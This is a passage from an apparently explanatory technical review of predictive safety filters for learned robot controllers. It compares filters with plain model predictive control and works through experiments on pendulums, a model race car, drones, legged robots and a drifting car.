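At every moment, the filter limits the torque to values for which h falls no faster than 0.2h per second, and applies the one closest to the proposal. Since h can lose at most 18% of its value in a second, it never reaches zero, and the pendulum stays in the ellipse where h is positive. The torque no longer jumped except when the proposal did, but the ellipse covers only about 19% of the permitted states.

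The predictive filter planned one second ahead, in N = 20 steps of 0.05 s, and every plan had to end in a terminal ellipse. Its safe set was slightly larger than the reachability filter's, because the reachability filter's 0.02 margin excludes some states.

Wabersich and colleagues measured each filter's total change to the proposed torque over the ten seconds. Of all the filters, the predictive filter with N = 20 changed it least and the one with N = 2 changed it most. The size of the safe set explains only part of this ranking. Even with N = 2, the predictive filter had a larger safe set than the switching and barrier filters, because the terminal ellipse alone covers about 23% of the permitted states.

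Filtering at N = 20 was smooth and permissive, but it required several orders of magnitude more computation during operation than the reachability and barrier filters. The reachability filter does most of its computation beforehand, and the barrier filter chooses one torque at a time without planning later ones.

As a benchmark, Wabersich and colleagues also computed an approximately ideal filter that knew the controller's proposals for the whole ten seconds. It overrode the controller for the first 1.8 seconds to bring the pendulum into a state from which the proposed torques would swing it back and forth within the limits, then passed every proposal on unchanged. In total, it changed the proposals far less than any practical filter did, and the differences among the four practical filters were small compared with this gap. Most of the remaining corrections on this task therefore came from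 not knowing the future proposals, which a better safe set cannot fix.

The ranking also depends on how Wabersich and colleagues tuned each filter. Their derivation allowed the barrier function to fall at up to 2h per second, ten times the rate they chose. A faster rate would have let more proposals through. A gentler balancing feedback could have given the switching filter a larger ellipse. The comparison is therefore evidence about these four designs on one pendulum, not about the four methods in general.

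### A race car with two kinds of driver

Tearle and colleagues tested a predictive filter in 2021 on a 1:28 scale model car, driven on a track 0.8 m wide. To their knowledge, this was the first experiment to show such a filter working on a complex, fast-moving nonlinear system. A motion capture system measured the car's position and heading, an estimator supplied the rest of the state, and a laptop computed the inputs and sent them to the car by radio.

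The filter planned 60 steps ahead and ran 80 times per second, so each plan covered 0.75 s. Its model had six state variables. The planning problem applied the track constraint only to the two front corners of a box around the car.

In one test, a person used a joystick to drive a lap of about ten seconds. The driver steered sensibly at first, and the filter's commands stayed close to the driver's. Then the driver deliberately missed bends and swerved toward the wall. The filter corrected the steering and the throttle, and the car stayed on the track.

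In the other test, the controller was a neural network trained to imitate an expert controller. The network received five numbers describing the car's motion relative to the track, plus the track's curvature at 30 points over the next 1.5 m. It first learned from a recorded demonstration and then drove the car itself. After each episode, the expert controller computed the actions it would have taken in the states the network had visited, and the network trained on these too. This method, called DAgger, requires a partly trained controller to drive the real car. The filter helped keep the car safe during these drives and while it came to a stop for retraining.

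In the first episode, the network proposed inputs that would have cut corners, and the filter intervened several times. By the fourth or fifth episode, it was driving close to the expert's racing line with almost no major interventions. Training with a filter didn't prevent this network from learning the task. It was trained on the expert's choices rather than the filtered inputs, so training discouraged unsafe proposals even without a penalty on interventions.

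Tearle and colleagues published the car's paths and inputs but no lap times, violation counts or measured solve times. Readers therefore cannot tell from these results how much the filter slowed either driver.

The safety theorem does not fully cover these drives either, because the filter had soft track limits, an imperfect terminal set and no margin for model error. The car stayed on the track in the human-driven lap, but the proof did not guarantee that it would. Conditions were also good, with a precise external measurement of the car's position and a track that never changed.

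Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the filter on a Crazyflie drone flown by a conventional linear feedback controller. With the filter running, the drone did not come close to its position limits, which they attribute to the large model uncertainty and strict speed limits. Allowing for more error strengthens the case that a filter is safe, but as these flights show, it can leave part of the permitted space unused.

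### A simulated landing

Wabersich and Zeilinger's nonlinear filter also had to keep a simulated quadrotor within its constraints while a learning algorithm tuned the landing controller. The quadrotor started from a hover at 3.5 m and had to reach a point 0.2 m above the ground, 3 m away along one horizontal axis and 2 m along the other. It was not allowed to descend below 0.175 m or move vertically faster than 1 m/s. The target was only 2.5 cm above the minimum height, so a slight overshoot would break the constraint.

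An inner controller handled the motors, so the filter could plan with ten state variables instead of twelve. The filter set the desired pitch, roll and vertical acceleration. The learned controller steered toward a target position without regard to the height limit, and some of its trial flights without the filter touched the ground. With the filter, the search produced a landing path that Wabersich and Zeilinger describe as safe.

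The drone landing tests model error more realistically than the pendulum swing-up in the same paper, where the model could be exact. A physics engine computed the drone's motion from its rotor forces, while the filter used a simplified model of the drone and its inner controller near hover. But the simulation had no damaged rotor or faulty sensor unless the researchers added one, so the test covers only the kinds of error that the simplification produced.

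### Walking and driving robots in 2026

Recent filters for real robots often omit the terminal set or even the planning. Of three examples from 2026, *Shield-Loco* is the closest to MPSC. It runs on the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 12 motorized joints. A neural network receives target positions for the feet and controls the joints 50 times per second. *Shield-Loco* filters the target positions, not the joint commands.

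The filter simulates the next five footsteps with a full physics model, which takes about 150 simulation steps. If it predicts a collision, it runs three rounds of search with 512 variations of the foot positions per round. In each round, it moves any foot position inside an obstacle to the nearest permitted spot and simulates the result. It then averages the variations, giving more weight to the better ones. A full search takes about 230,000 simulation steps, and the filter plans three times per second. Meanwhile, the neural network keeps the robot balanced using the most recent foot positions.

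In simulation, with obstacle positions known exactly, the robot still touched obstacles in about 30 time steps per episode. Barrier-function and reachability filters did worse, but both modelled the robot as a simple wheeled vehicle, which ignores where the legs go. Some contacts remained possible because the feet do not always land on their targets and because the optimizer penalizes collisions heavily rather than forbidding them. The researchers also tested the filter on the real robot and report that it substantially reduced violations, though they do not prove that violations cannot occur.

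*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) instead uses a neural network as the filter for a wheeled robot that has to avoid people and objects. The network was trained entirely in simulation to reproduce the decisions of barrier functions from camera images alone. In tests on a real robot with several navigation controllers, the filter increased the share of runs without collisions and the share that reached the goal. Occasionally the robot ran out of time because the filter slowed it down in crowded areas.

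The humanoid in *FAITH* also has a learned filter, which does not plan with a model. On a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, a laser scanner measured the distance to the nearest obstacle in 64 directions ten times per second, while the controller ran at 50 Hz. After a light push, the robot regained its balance without touching nearby boxes. *FAITH* presents this as a demonstration and states explicitly that the controller has no formal guarantee. It does not report safety statistics for the hardware or the effects of sensor noise or delays.

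These tests show that filters can run on machines far more complex than a miniature car. They are weaker evidence for MPSC itself, because none of the three filters has a backup plan that provably ends in an invariant set. *Shield-Loco* explains that its designers avoided such a set because, for general walking, it is extremely hard to work out which states a robot can still recover from.

### How long each decision takes

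A filter has to deliver its input before the next time step begins, so its longest computing time matters more than its average. If it misses the deadline, it has to fall back on the stored plan.

The table lists the available computing times. Two of its examples come from *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (Didier and Zeilinger, 2024), which compares the predictive control barrier function with a learned approximation of it. The function brings a machine back within its constraints after a violation.

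| System | State variables and inputs | Planned ahead | Processor | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miniature race car | 6 and 2 | 60 steps, 0.75 s | Intel Core i7-9750H | 12.5 ms available |
| Four-legged robot | full physics model | 5 footsteps | Nvidia RTX 3090 | 333 ms available |
| Wheeled robot with camera | no planning model | none | Nvidia Jetson Orin NX | 9.2 ms |
| Simulated pendulum, original method | 2 and 1 | 10 steps, 1 s | not given | 21 ms |
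| Simulated pendulum, learned method | 2 and 1 | 1 step | not given | 11 ms |
| Simulated car, original method | 5 and 2 | 50 steps, 1 s | not given | 500 ms |
| Simulated car, learned method | 5 and 2 | 1 step | not given | 0.26 ms to certify, 37 ms to correct |

The figures for the race car and the four-legged robot are the time between plans, not measured solve times. Where the sources specify, the other figures are averages, so individual decisions may have taken longer. The number of state variables does not reliably predict computing time. The race car had more state variables than the simulated car and a longer horizon in steps, yet the time between its plans was only a fortieth of the simulated car's computing time. The simulated car had to avoid nine obstacles, and its original method solves two optimization problems per step instead of one.

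The race car's filter also saved computing time by solving its optimization problem only approximately. A common method for nonlinear programs approximates the problem near the current guess with a quadratic program, solves that, and repeats from the improved guess. Tearle and colleagues used a real-time version that does only one round per time step and starts the next round from the result. This works well when the problem changes little between steps. However, the proof of recursive feasibility assumes that the plan satisfies the nonlinear model exactly, which it may not do after a single round.

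A shorter horizon also reduces computing time. On the pendulum, going from N = 20 to N = 2 cuts the number of planned torques from 20 to 2, but the safe set is smaller and there is more correction. Wabersich and colleagues plotted the safe set for N = 5 too, and its size was between the other two.

A filter can also skip the optimization when a faster check is enough. For example, with the cart at p = 0 and a speed of 2, the computer can simulate the proposed +1 followed by full braking. The simulated cart stops in time, so a filter with N = 4 can certify the proposal without searching for another plan. If the simulated cart passed the limit, the filter would solve the full problem.

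Such a check does not weaken an MPSC filter's guarantee as long as the simulated sequence meets every condition of the planning problem, including any tightened limits. It lowers the average computing time but not the worst case, since the filter still has to optimize when the machine is close to danger. The processor must therefore be as fast as it would be without the check, unless it is acceptable for the filter to use its stored plan at those moments.

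### A learned replacement for the long plan

Didier and Zeilinger also speed up the slow decisions. The predictive control barrier function h_PB(x) summarizes a whole plan in one number, the smallest weighted constraint violation. They compute this number for many states in advance and train a neural network ĥ to predict it, so the filter only has to look one step ahead during operation.

If the proposed input is permitted and ĥ(f(x, u_L)) is at most zero, the filter applies it. This requires one step of the model and one evaluation of the network. Otherwise, the filter calculates how much the best permitted input could reduce ĥ:

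D(x) = max over u in U of ĥ(x) − ĥ(f(x, u))

It then solves

minimize ‖u − u_L‖ over u in U

subject to ĥ(f(x, u)) ≤ ĥ(x) − cD(x)

where c is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses (1 is allowed, 0 is not). For example, suppose ĥ is 0.3 now and the best input would lower it to 0.1, so D is 0.2. With c = 1, the filter has to achieve the full reduction. With c = 0.5, it can use any input that lowers ĥ to 0.2 or less, which leaves the learned controller more influence during a recovery. The problem always has a solution, because the input that achieves D(x) meets the condition.

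The function h_PB is continuous, so it is better suited to a neural network than the filter's output is. In front of an obstacle, that output can jump from a hard left turn to a hard right one, and a continuous network trained on it directly could produce something in between.

#### What remains of the guarantee

Let e be the largest difference between ĥ and h_PB in the region where the method is valid, and let Δ(x) be the reduction that the original theory guarantees for the exact function. After one step of the learned filter's correction, Didier and Zeilinger's proof gives

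h_PB(x⁺) − h_PB(x) ≤ −cΔ(x) + 4e

Far from the safe set, the first term can outweigh the second, and the true violation measure then falls. Close to the set, Δ(x) becomes small and the network's error can cancel the progress. With c = 0.5 and e = 0.01, for example, the bound guarantees progress only where Δ(x) is greater than 0.08. The theorem therefore guarantees that the machine approaches the safe set and stays near it if e is small enough, but no longer that it stays strictly within the limits. The original guarantee holds again when e = 0.

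The error has a maximum because both functions are continuous and the region is bounded, but testing the network does not establish its value. Didier and Zeilinger check the network on separate data, and a small average error there does not rule out a larger error at a state they did not sample. The proof that the simulated car approaches the safe set therefore relies on a condition whose numerical values nobody has verified.

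Prediction errors also cause needless interventions. Inside the safe set, h_PB is exactly zero, so if the network predicts slightly more than zero, the filter treats a safe state as unsafe. Didier and Zeilinger therefore train the network on an extended function that is negative inside the set. Its magnitude there is the smallest margin between the best plan and any of its tightened limits, so small errors change the sign only near the edge of the set.

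One test used a linearized pendulum, two deliberately crude networks, 10,000 random states and a proposed torque of zero. Inside the safe set, the network without the extension changed the proposals 9.3 times as much in total as the original method did. With the extension, the factor was 3.5. Lowering c from 1 to 0.2 reduced the factors to 1.9 without the extension and 1.4 with it. The extension thus compensates for only some of the network's inaccuracy.

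#### The simulated car

In the car simulation, the performance controller tried to cross an area with nine round obstacles at 3 m/s without any information about them. The filter steered and braked the car around the obstacles in all five runs shown, each 70 steps long. Certifying a proposal took 0.26 ms on average, and correcting one took 37 ms. The original method took 500 ms, about 1,900 and 13 times as long, respectively.

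Even the faster correction, at 37 ms, would have been too slow for a real car with the same computer and software, because each time step lasted only 20 ms. At 3 m/s, a car travels 11 cm in 37 ms, more than the length of 9 cm in the model. With the original method, it would travel 1.5 m before receiving a correction. The gain was smaller for the pendulum, 11 ms against 21 ms, and part of it may come from the different optimization software the two methods used.

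The learned method does much of its computing before operation. For the car, Didier and Zeilinger collected about 12 million training states in 20 hours and 6 million validation states in 16 hours, using 48 processor cores. Training the network took another 2.2 hours. For the pendulum, they collected about 350,000 states in 45 minutes. The car's network receives only the car's own state, so the obstacles' positions are built into its training data. If an obstacle moves, the network's predictions are wrong until the designer collects new data and retrains it, whereas a filter that plans during operation only needs the new position.

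## How it compares with plain model predictive control

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that designers can build a predictive safety filter on any MPC scheme, and that the filter inherits the scheme's safety and recursive feasibility. Both methods can use the same model, limits, horizon and terminal set, so the basic difference is what the optimizer minimizes.

Plain MPC minimizes the cost of the whole plan,

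ℓ(x_0, u_0) + … + ℓ(x_(N−1), u_(N−1)) + V_f(x_N)

where the stage cost ℓ is the cost of one step and the terminal cost V_f estimates the cost of everything after the horizon. The filter minimizes only ‖u_L − u_0‖.

Take the cart at p = 6 and v = 2 with N = 3, and suppose its task is to get to p = 10. A plain MPC for this task can use ℓ = (p − 10)² and no terminal cost. Its best plan is to coast for one second and then brake at full strength for two, because every other permitted plan leaves the cart further from 10 after the first second. It applies 0 and has no use for a proposal. The filter's output depends on the proposal:

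| Proposed input | Plain MPC applies | Filter applies |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | 0 | 0 |

The two methods agree in the last row only because of the chosen task. Coasting is both the fastest safe way to reach 10 and the safe input closest to a push forward. In the first two rows, the filter lets the controller brake early, even though this delays the cart's arrival.

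### Writing the task as a cost

The quality of the driving depends on the cost, the model and the horizon in plain MPC, but mainly on the learned controller when a filter is used. With a filter, the designer can describe the task with any reward that the learner can measure.

Suppose the cart carries an open tank of water, and the reward is the amount of water left at the end of the run. A reinforcement learning algorithm needs only a scale to weigh the tank. Plain MPC needs a formula that predicts the spillage from the planned motion, which requires a model of how the water sloshes. In practice, an engineer would probably choose a simpler cost function, such as a penalty on rapid changes of acceleration, and adjust its weight until little water spills. Wabersich and colleagues point out that engineers still do this tuning by hand, which often takes considerable experience.

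Software can take over part of the tuning. Schoellig and colleagues describe Bayesian optimization, which runs the machine with one set of controller parameters, measures the result, and uses a statistical model of all results so far to choose the next set. It typically adjusts between a few and several tens of parameters. The measured result can be the weight of the water, so plain MPC can also learn from a reward that has no formula. However, Bayesian optimization can only find the best controller among those that the chosen form of the cost function can produce. A neural network can represent a much wider range of controllers, but it usually needs far more data.

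A safety filter still needs a model, an error bound, a terminal set and a horizon, as plain MPC does if it is to guarantee that the constraints are met. Instead of writing a cost function, the designer has to design a reward function and train a controller.

### Horizon and computing load

The filter can often use a shorter horizon than plain MPC, because checking that a machine can still stop requires predicting less far ahead than driving it well. The difference is greatest when the cost function is sparse, meaning that it gives no indication of progress. Didier notes that plain MPC can struggle with sparse costs and that learning-based methods can overcome the problem.

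For example, suppose the cart stands at p = 0 and the cost is 1 for every second until it comes to rest at p = 10. The shortest possible trip takes seven seconds. With N = 3, every plan has a cost of 3, whether the cart sets off or stays still, so minimizing the cost does not favor either. With N = 7, the trip and standing still both have a cost of 7, so plain MPC needs a horizon of at least 8 for the trip to have the lower cost.

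A learned controller can learn through trial and error to make the trip by accelerating for two seconds, coasting for three and braking for two. A filter with N = 3 certifies all of these inputs, because the cart never exceeds 2 m/s and can always stop within the remaining two steps.

The designer can also improve plain MPC by changing its cost. If the cost is the squared distance to 10, a cart with N = 3 sets off immediately, because every plan that moves it forward has a lower cost than staying. A terminal cost that estimates the remaining travel time would have the same effect, and reinforcement learning can provide that estimate. A short horizon therefore weakens plain MPC only when neither the stage cost nor the terminal cost reflects what happens beyond the horizon.

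The filter takes no less computation than MPC with the same horizon. Its optimization problem has the same unknowns and constraints as the corresponding MPC problem, and Wabersich and Zeilinger judge that their nonlinear filter takes about as much computation as MPC that makes no allowance for model error. Running the learned controller adds to this. Any saving comes from using a shorter horizon or from skipping the optimization when a quick check is enough.

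Engineers can speed up plain MPC by solving its problem for many states in advance and training a neural network to imitate the solutions. According to Schoellig and colleagues, this approximate MPC is often much faster than the original and takes the same time at every step, but it has had few applications on hardware so far. The network's errors can also violate the constraints, as with any other learned controller, and a designer can add a safety filter after it.

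### Stability

Staying within limits is a weaker property than stability. A controller makes a target state asymptotically stable if a machine that starts near the target stays near it and eventually settles there. Engineers can use plain MPC's cost function to prove this, but a basic filter doesn't guarantee it.

The cart shows how the proof works. At p = 6 and v = 2, the best plan passes through 8 and 9.5 and ends at 10, so its cost is 4² + 2² + 0.5² = 20.25. One second later, the first term, 16, drops out. Staying at 10 for another step adds nothing, so the shifted plan has a cost of 4.25, and the new best plan's cost cannot be higher. The best plan's cost falls from 20.25 to 4.25, then to 0.25 and to 0. In general, it falls at each step by at least the stage cost of the current state, which forces the machine toward the target.

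If a plan ends somewhere other than the target, the additional step has a nonzero stage cost. The terminal cost must then fall by at least the stage cost whenever the terminal controller acts. A terminal set that suffices for a filter, such as all standstill states up to p = 10, may therefore not suffice for this proof.

A basic filter doesn't require any total to fall, so it can keep the cart within its limit while letting it move away forever. Suppose the cart's controller proposes −1 at every step, starting from p = 6 and v = 2. With N = 3, the cart stops at 8, reverses, and eventually moves backward at a constant 2 m/s. The filter prevents it from going faster because it could then no longer stop within the horizon.

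#### A filter with a budget

Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, add the missing total as a constraint. Their filter still minimizes the change to the proposed input, but it also calculates the cost J of each plan in the way plain MPC does, and accepts only plans with

J ≤ J_B(k)

The bound J_B works like a budget. It starts at γ times the cost of the best MPC plan, where γ is at least 1. After each step, the filter sets

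J_B(k+1) = J*(k) − ζℓ(x(k), u_0*)

where J*(k) is the cost of the plan it has just chosen and ζ is a number between a small positive minimum and 1. The shifted plan costs at most J*(k) − ℓ(x(k), u_0*), so it always fits the new budget and the filter remains recursively feasible.

Suppose the cart stands at p = 6, its target is a standstill at p = 8, and its controller always proposes 0. A basic filter certifies 0 and leaves the cart where it is. For the filter with a budget, let the stage cost be ℓ = (p − 8)² + v² and N = 4, and require every plan to end at the target. The best plan starts with +1 and has a total cost of 8.275. With γ = 1, no other plan stays within the budget, so the filter applies +1 and the cart moves to p = 6.5 with v = 1.

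The choice of ζ affects the next step. With ζ = 1, the budget falls by the full stage cost of 4, to 4.275. Coasting would have a cost of at least 4.5, which exceeds the budget, so the filter changes the proposed input from 0 to about −0.23. With ζ = 0.1, the budget falls only to 7.875, and the filter certifies the input of 0.

The budget can never fall below zero, so adding up the reductions shows that the stage costs along the actual path total at most γ/ζ times the cost of the first MPC plan, if ζ stays constant. For the cart, this is 8.275 with ζ = 1 and 82.75 with ζ = 0.1. By choosing ζ, a designer sets how closely the filtered machine must match the performance of plain MPC. Milios and colleagues also allow ζ to change while the machine is running.

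This version guarantees that the machine converges to the target, but it may reach the target and leave again while some of the budget remains. This can be useful for collecting data, because the machine can explore and still end each run at the same place, but it is undesirable for keeping a car in its lane. Milios and colleagues therefore prove a stricter result for a budget that also depends on how far the machine currently is from its target. This budget is zero at the target, so the machine has to stay there.

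The converging version was demonstrated on a simulated car whose human driver changed lanes twice. The filter followed a moving reference instead of a fixed target, planned 30 steps ahead at 0.02 s per step, and let the optimizer choose ζ between 0.1 and 1 at each step.

*Predictive stability filters for nonlinear dynamical systems affected by disturbances* (2024) extends the idea to machines with model error. It also requires a cost-like function to decrease, but defines that function through an MPC-style planning problem, so the designer doesn't have to find a formula for it. Didier's thesis, which includes this work, generalizes it from a single target state to a target set.

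These guarantees require the designer to specify where the machine should settle, or a reference for it to follow. Without a known target, the budget cannot be defined. The requirement can also shrink the safe set. In the example, plans must end at p = 8 within four seconds, so a cart standing more than 4 m away has no valid plan, even though it is safe.

### Model error

A wrong model threatens safety in both methods in the same way, and the remedies are the same tubes and tightened limits.

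Model error affects the task more directly in plain MPC, because the controller also uses the model to choose the best plan. Suppose the track has a slight slope that the model omits, so the cart loses 0.1 m/s every second. The target is a standstill at p = 9.5, and a plain MPC with N = 2 requires its plans to end there. When the cart stands at 9.4, the plan is to gain 0.1 m/s and then lose it, which would cover the missing 0.1 m. The MPC applies +0.1, the slope cancels it, and the cart does not move. This repeats at every later step, so the cart remains 0.1 m short.

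A controller that trains on the real cart can learn to hold it at 9.5 with a constant input of +0.1. A filter with the same wrong model certifies that input, because the model still predicts that the cart could stop well before 10. The model error would affect the task only near the edge of the safe set, where the filter begins to intervene.

The advantage depends on where the learned controller trained. If it trained in a simulator that also omits the slope, it may stop short too. Engineers can also correct plain MPC by estimating the slope from the persistent error and adding it to the model.

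### When one optimizer is enough

Plain MPC is a strong option when the model is good and the task has a clear cost function. A single optimizer handles the task and the constraints together, which avoids the repeated corrections and chattering that can occur when a learned controller chooses inputs and a separate filter changes them.

For the cart at p = 6 and v = 2 with N = 4, a plain MPC that minimizes the sum of the squared inputs brakes steadily at −0.5. If a controller always proposes +1, a basic filter lets the cart coast first and then has to brake at full strength.

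Plain MPC also adapts quickly to a new target. To make the cart stop at 8 instead of 10, the designer changes one number in the cost. With ℓ = (p − 8)² and N = 3, the MPC immediately applies −0.9. A learned controller would need more training, unless it had already been trained on different targets.

Supporters of filters reply that many tasks do not meet these conditions. Keeping a machine safe is generally easier than controlling it optimally, so Wabersich and Zeilinger argue for using a model only for safety. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues think that combinations of learning and model-based control, including learning-based MPC, are less adaptable to different machines and tasks than model-free reinforcement learning. A filter also works with a human driver, even though no cost function includes the driver's intentions.

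The filter alone does have an easier problem to solve, but the learner still has to solve the harder problem of doing the task well, often with a great deal of data. A filter is therefore most attractive when learning can find behavior that engineers could not easily obtain from a model and a cost function. For stopping a cart at a given point, this approach adds a training phase and a second controller for little benefit.

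### Combinations of MPC and learning

The survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) finds that the two methods have nearly complementary advantages, mainly because they use a model of the environment differently. It reports a large and growing number of combinations, and a filter is one of them. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025) lists the filter next to the opposite arrangement, in which a network learns the control law of an MPC.

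#### A learned model inside MPC

Learning-based MPC keeps the cost function and the optimizer but learns the model, or a correction to it, from data. Wabersich and colleagues cite an off-road vehicle that followed paths cautiously in its first trials, when the model was uncertain, and performed very well once the uncertainty had fallen. Some model-based reinforcement learning algorithms similarly choose each action by searching through a learned model's predictions, and Schoellig and colleagues regard this search as a form of MPC.

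When Wabersich and Zeilinger introduced their nonlinear filter, they wrote that existing learning-based MPC methods typically lacked rigorous guarantees, were too cautious or worked only for a narrow class of systems. They also objected that learning-based MPC always ties the machine to a model-based controller. This last objection still holds, because MPC is model-based by definition. The others favor filters less clearly, because filters use the same kinds of learned models and error bounds. The 2026 tutorial by Schoellig and colleagues lists MPC with Bayesian regression or Gaussian processes among the methods that can guarantee constraints with a chosen probability.

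Another variant uses recorded data in place of a fitted model. For a linear machine, if the recorded inputs were varied enough, every possible short trajectory is a weighted sum of pieces of the recording, so the optimizer can search over the weights. Schoellig and colleagues tested this data-driven predictive control in a simulated task of reaching a goal using only position measurements. On flat ground, where the motion was linear, the controller needed at least 51 time steps of data in theory. With far fewer, the planning problem had no solution, and with 51 or more, the controller behaved exactly like MPC with a perfect model. On bumpy ground with noisy measurements, it needed more data and some error always remained.

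#### A learned cost inside MPC

Learning can also adjust the cost function that the MPC minimizes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Zarrouki and others on MPC for self-driving cars, in which a learning algorithm switches between sets of cost weights while the car is driving. The algorithm can choose only from sets that the designers optimized beforehand, so a bad choice produces a different but still reasonable driving style.

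A learned component within MPC has much less influence than a learned controller behind a safety filter, because the MPC still chooses every input and enforces the limits. The learned component is also less free to discover unusual behavior.

#### Filters with some of MPC's cost

In practice, filters often include objective terms from plain MPC. Jun and Joa's parking filter penalizes control effort and deviations from a desired speed, and the filter by Zhou and colleagues penalizes changes along its plan. These penalties make the motion smoother and the optimization easier to solve, but they may cause the filter to change a proposal that was already safe. As their weight grows relative to that of the distance from the proposal, the filter behaves more like plain MPC and the proposal has less influence on its output.

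### A head-to-head test with a drifting car

*safe-control-gym* (2021) lets researchers compare such methods under the same constraints and disturbances. It simulates a cart with a pole and two kinds of quadrotor, and supports traditional controllers, learning-based controllers and reinforcement learning. The review *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) used it to run several methods, including a PPO controller with an MPSC filter on the cart and pole.

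Zhou and colleagues compared a filtered learner directly with MPC. Their simulated car had to follow a curved path while drifting, with its rear tires sliding and its nose pointing into the bend. All versions used the same low-level controller, itself an MPC, to steer the car and drive its rear wheels. They differed in the planner above it, which chose how sharply the car should turn.

One planner was an MPC from earlier work, adapted to paths of varying curvature. The other was a neural network that trained for up to 3,000 episodes of 18 seconds. It proposed a curvature and corrected the low-level controller's estimate of the road's friction. A predictive filter with ten planning steps then adjusted the curvature to keep the car within 1.5 m of the path and 0.2 radians of its direction.

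The table gives the root-mean-square distance from the path. The MPC's settings were the same on all four tracks.

| Track | MPC planner | Learned planner with filter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training track | 0.36 m | 0.13 m | 64% |
| New track 1 | 0.49 m | 0.35 m | 29% |
| New track 2 | 0.37 m | 0.26 m | 30% |
| New track 3 | 0.53 m | 0.39 m | 26% |

The learned planner did better than the MPC planner on every track, but its lead was less than half as large on tracks it had not trained on. The MPC planner needed 3.6 times as much computing time on average and 4.1 times as much in the worst case. Training the learned planner with the filter took 19 hours and 15 minutes, about two and a half hours longer than without it.

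The filter was responsible for only part of the improvement over MPC. On the training track, the learned planner with the filter strayed 49.6% less from the path, on average, than the MPC planner. The published figures imply that the learned planner was already about 32% better than MPC without the filter. Filters don't usually improve performance this much. This one did so possibly because it also smoothed the planned curvature, which a basic filter does not do.

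The MPC planner also used a fixed friction value, while the learned planner could correct it. Learning the friction reduced the error in the car's drifting motion by 11.5% compared with a network that learned only the curvature. An MPC planner with its own friction estimate would have been a stronger baseline and would have shown more clearly how much the car gained from a learned controller.

The test provides little evidence about how safe MPSC is. The filter had no terminal set, and its model held the car's speed, sideways slip and rate of turning constant over the horizon. Early in training, the filter corrected the network heavily, but episodes still ended early because the car drifted more than 5 m from the path. That cutoff was more than three times the maximum distance the filter was supposed to enforce.
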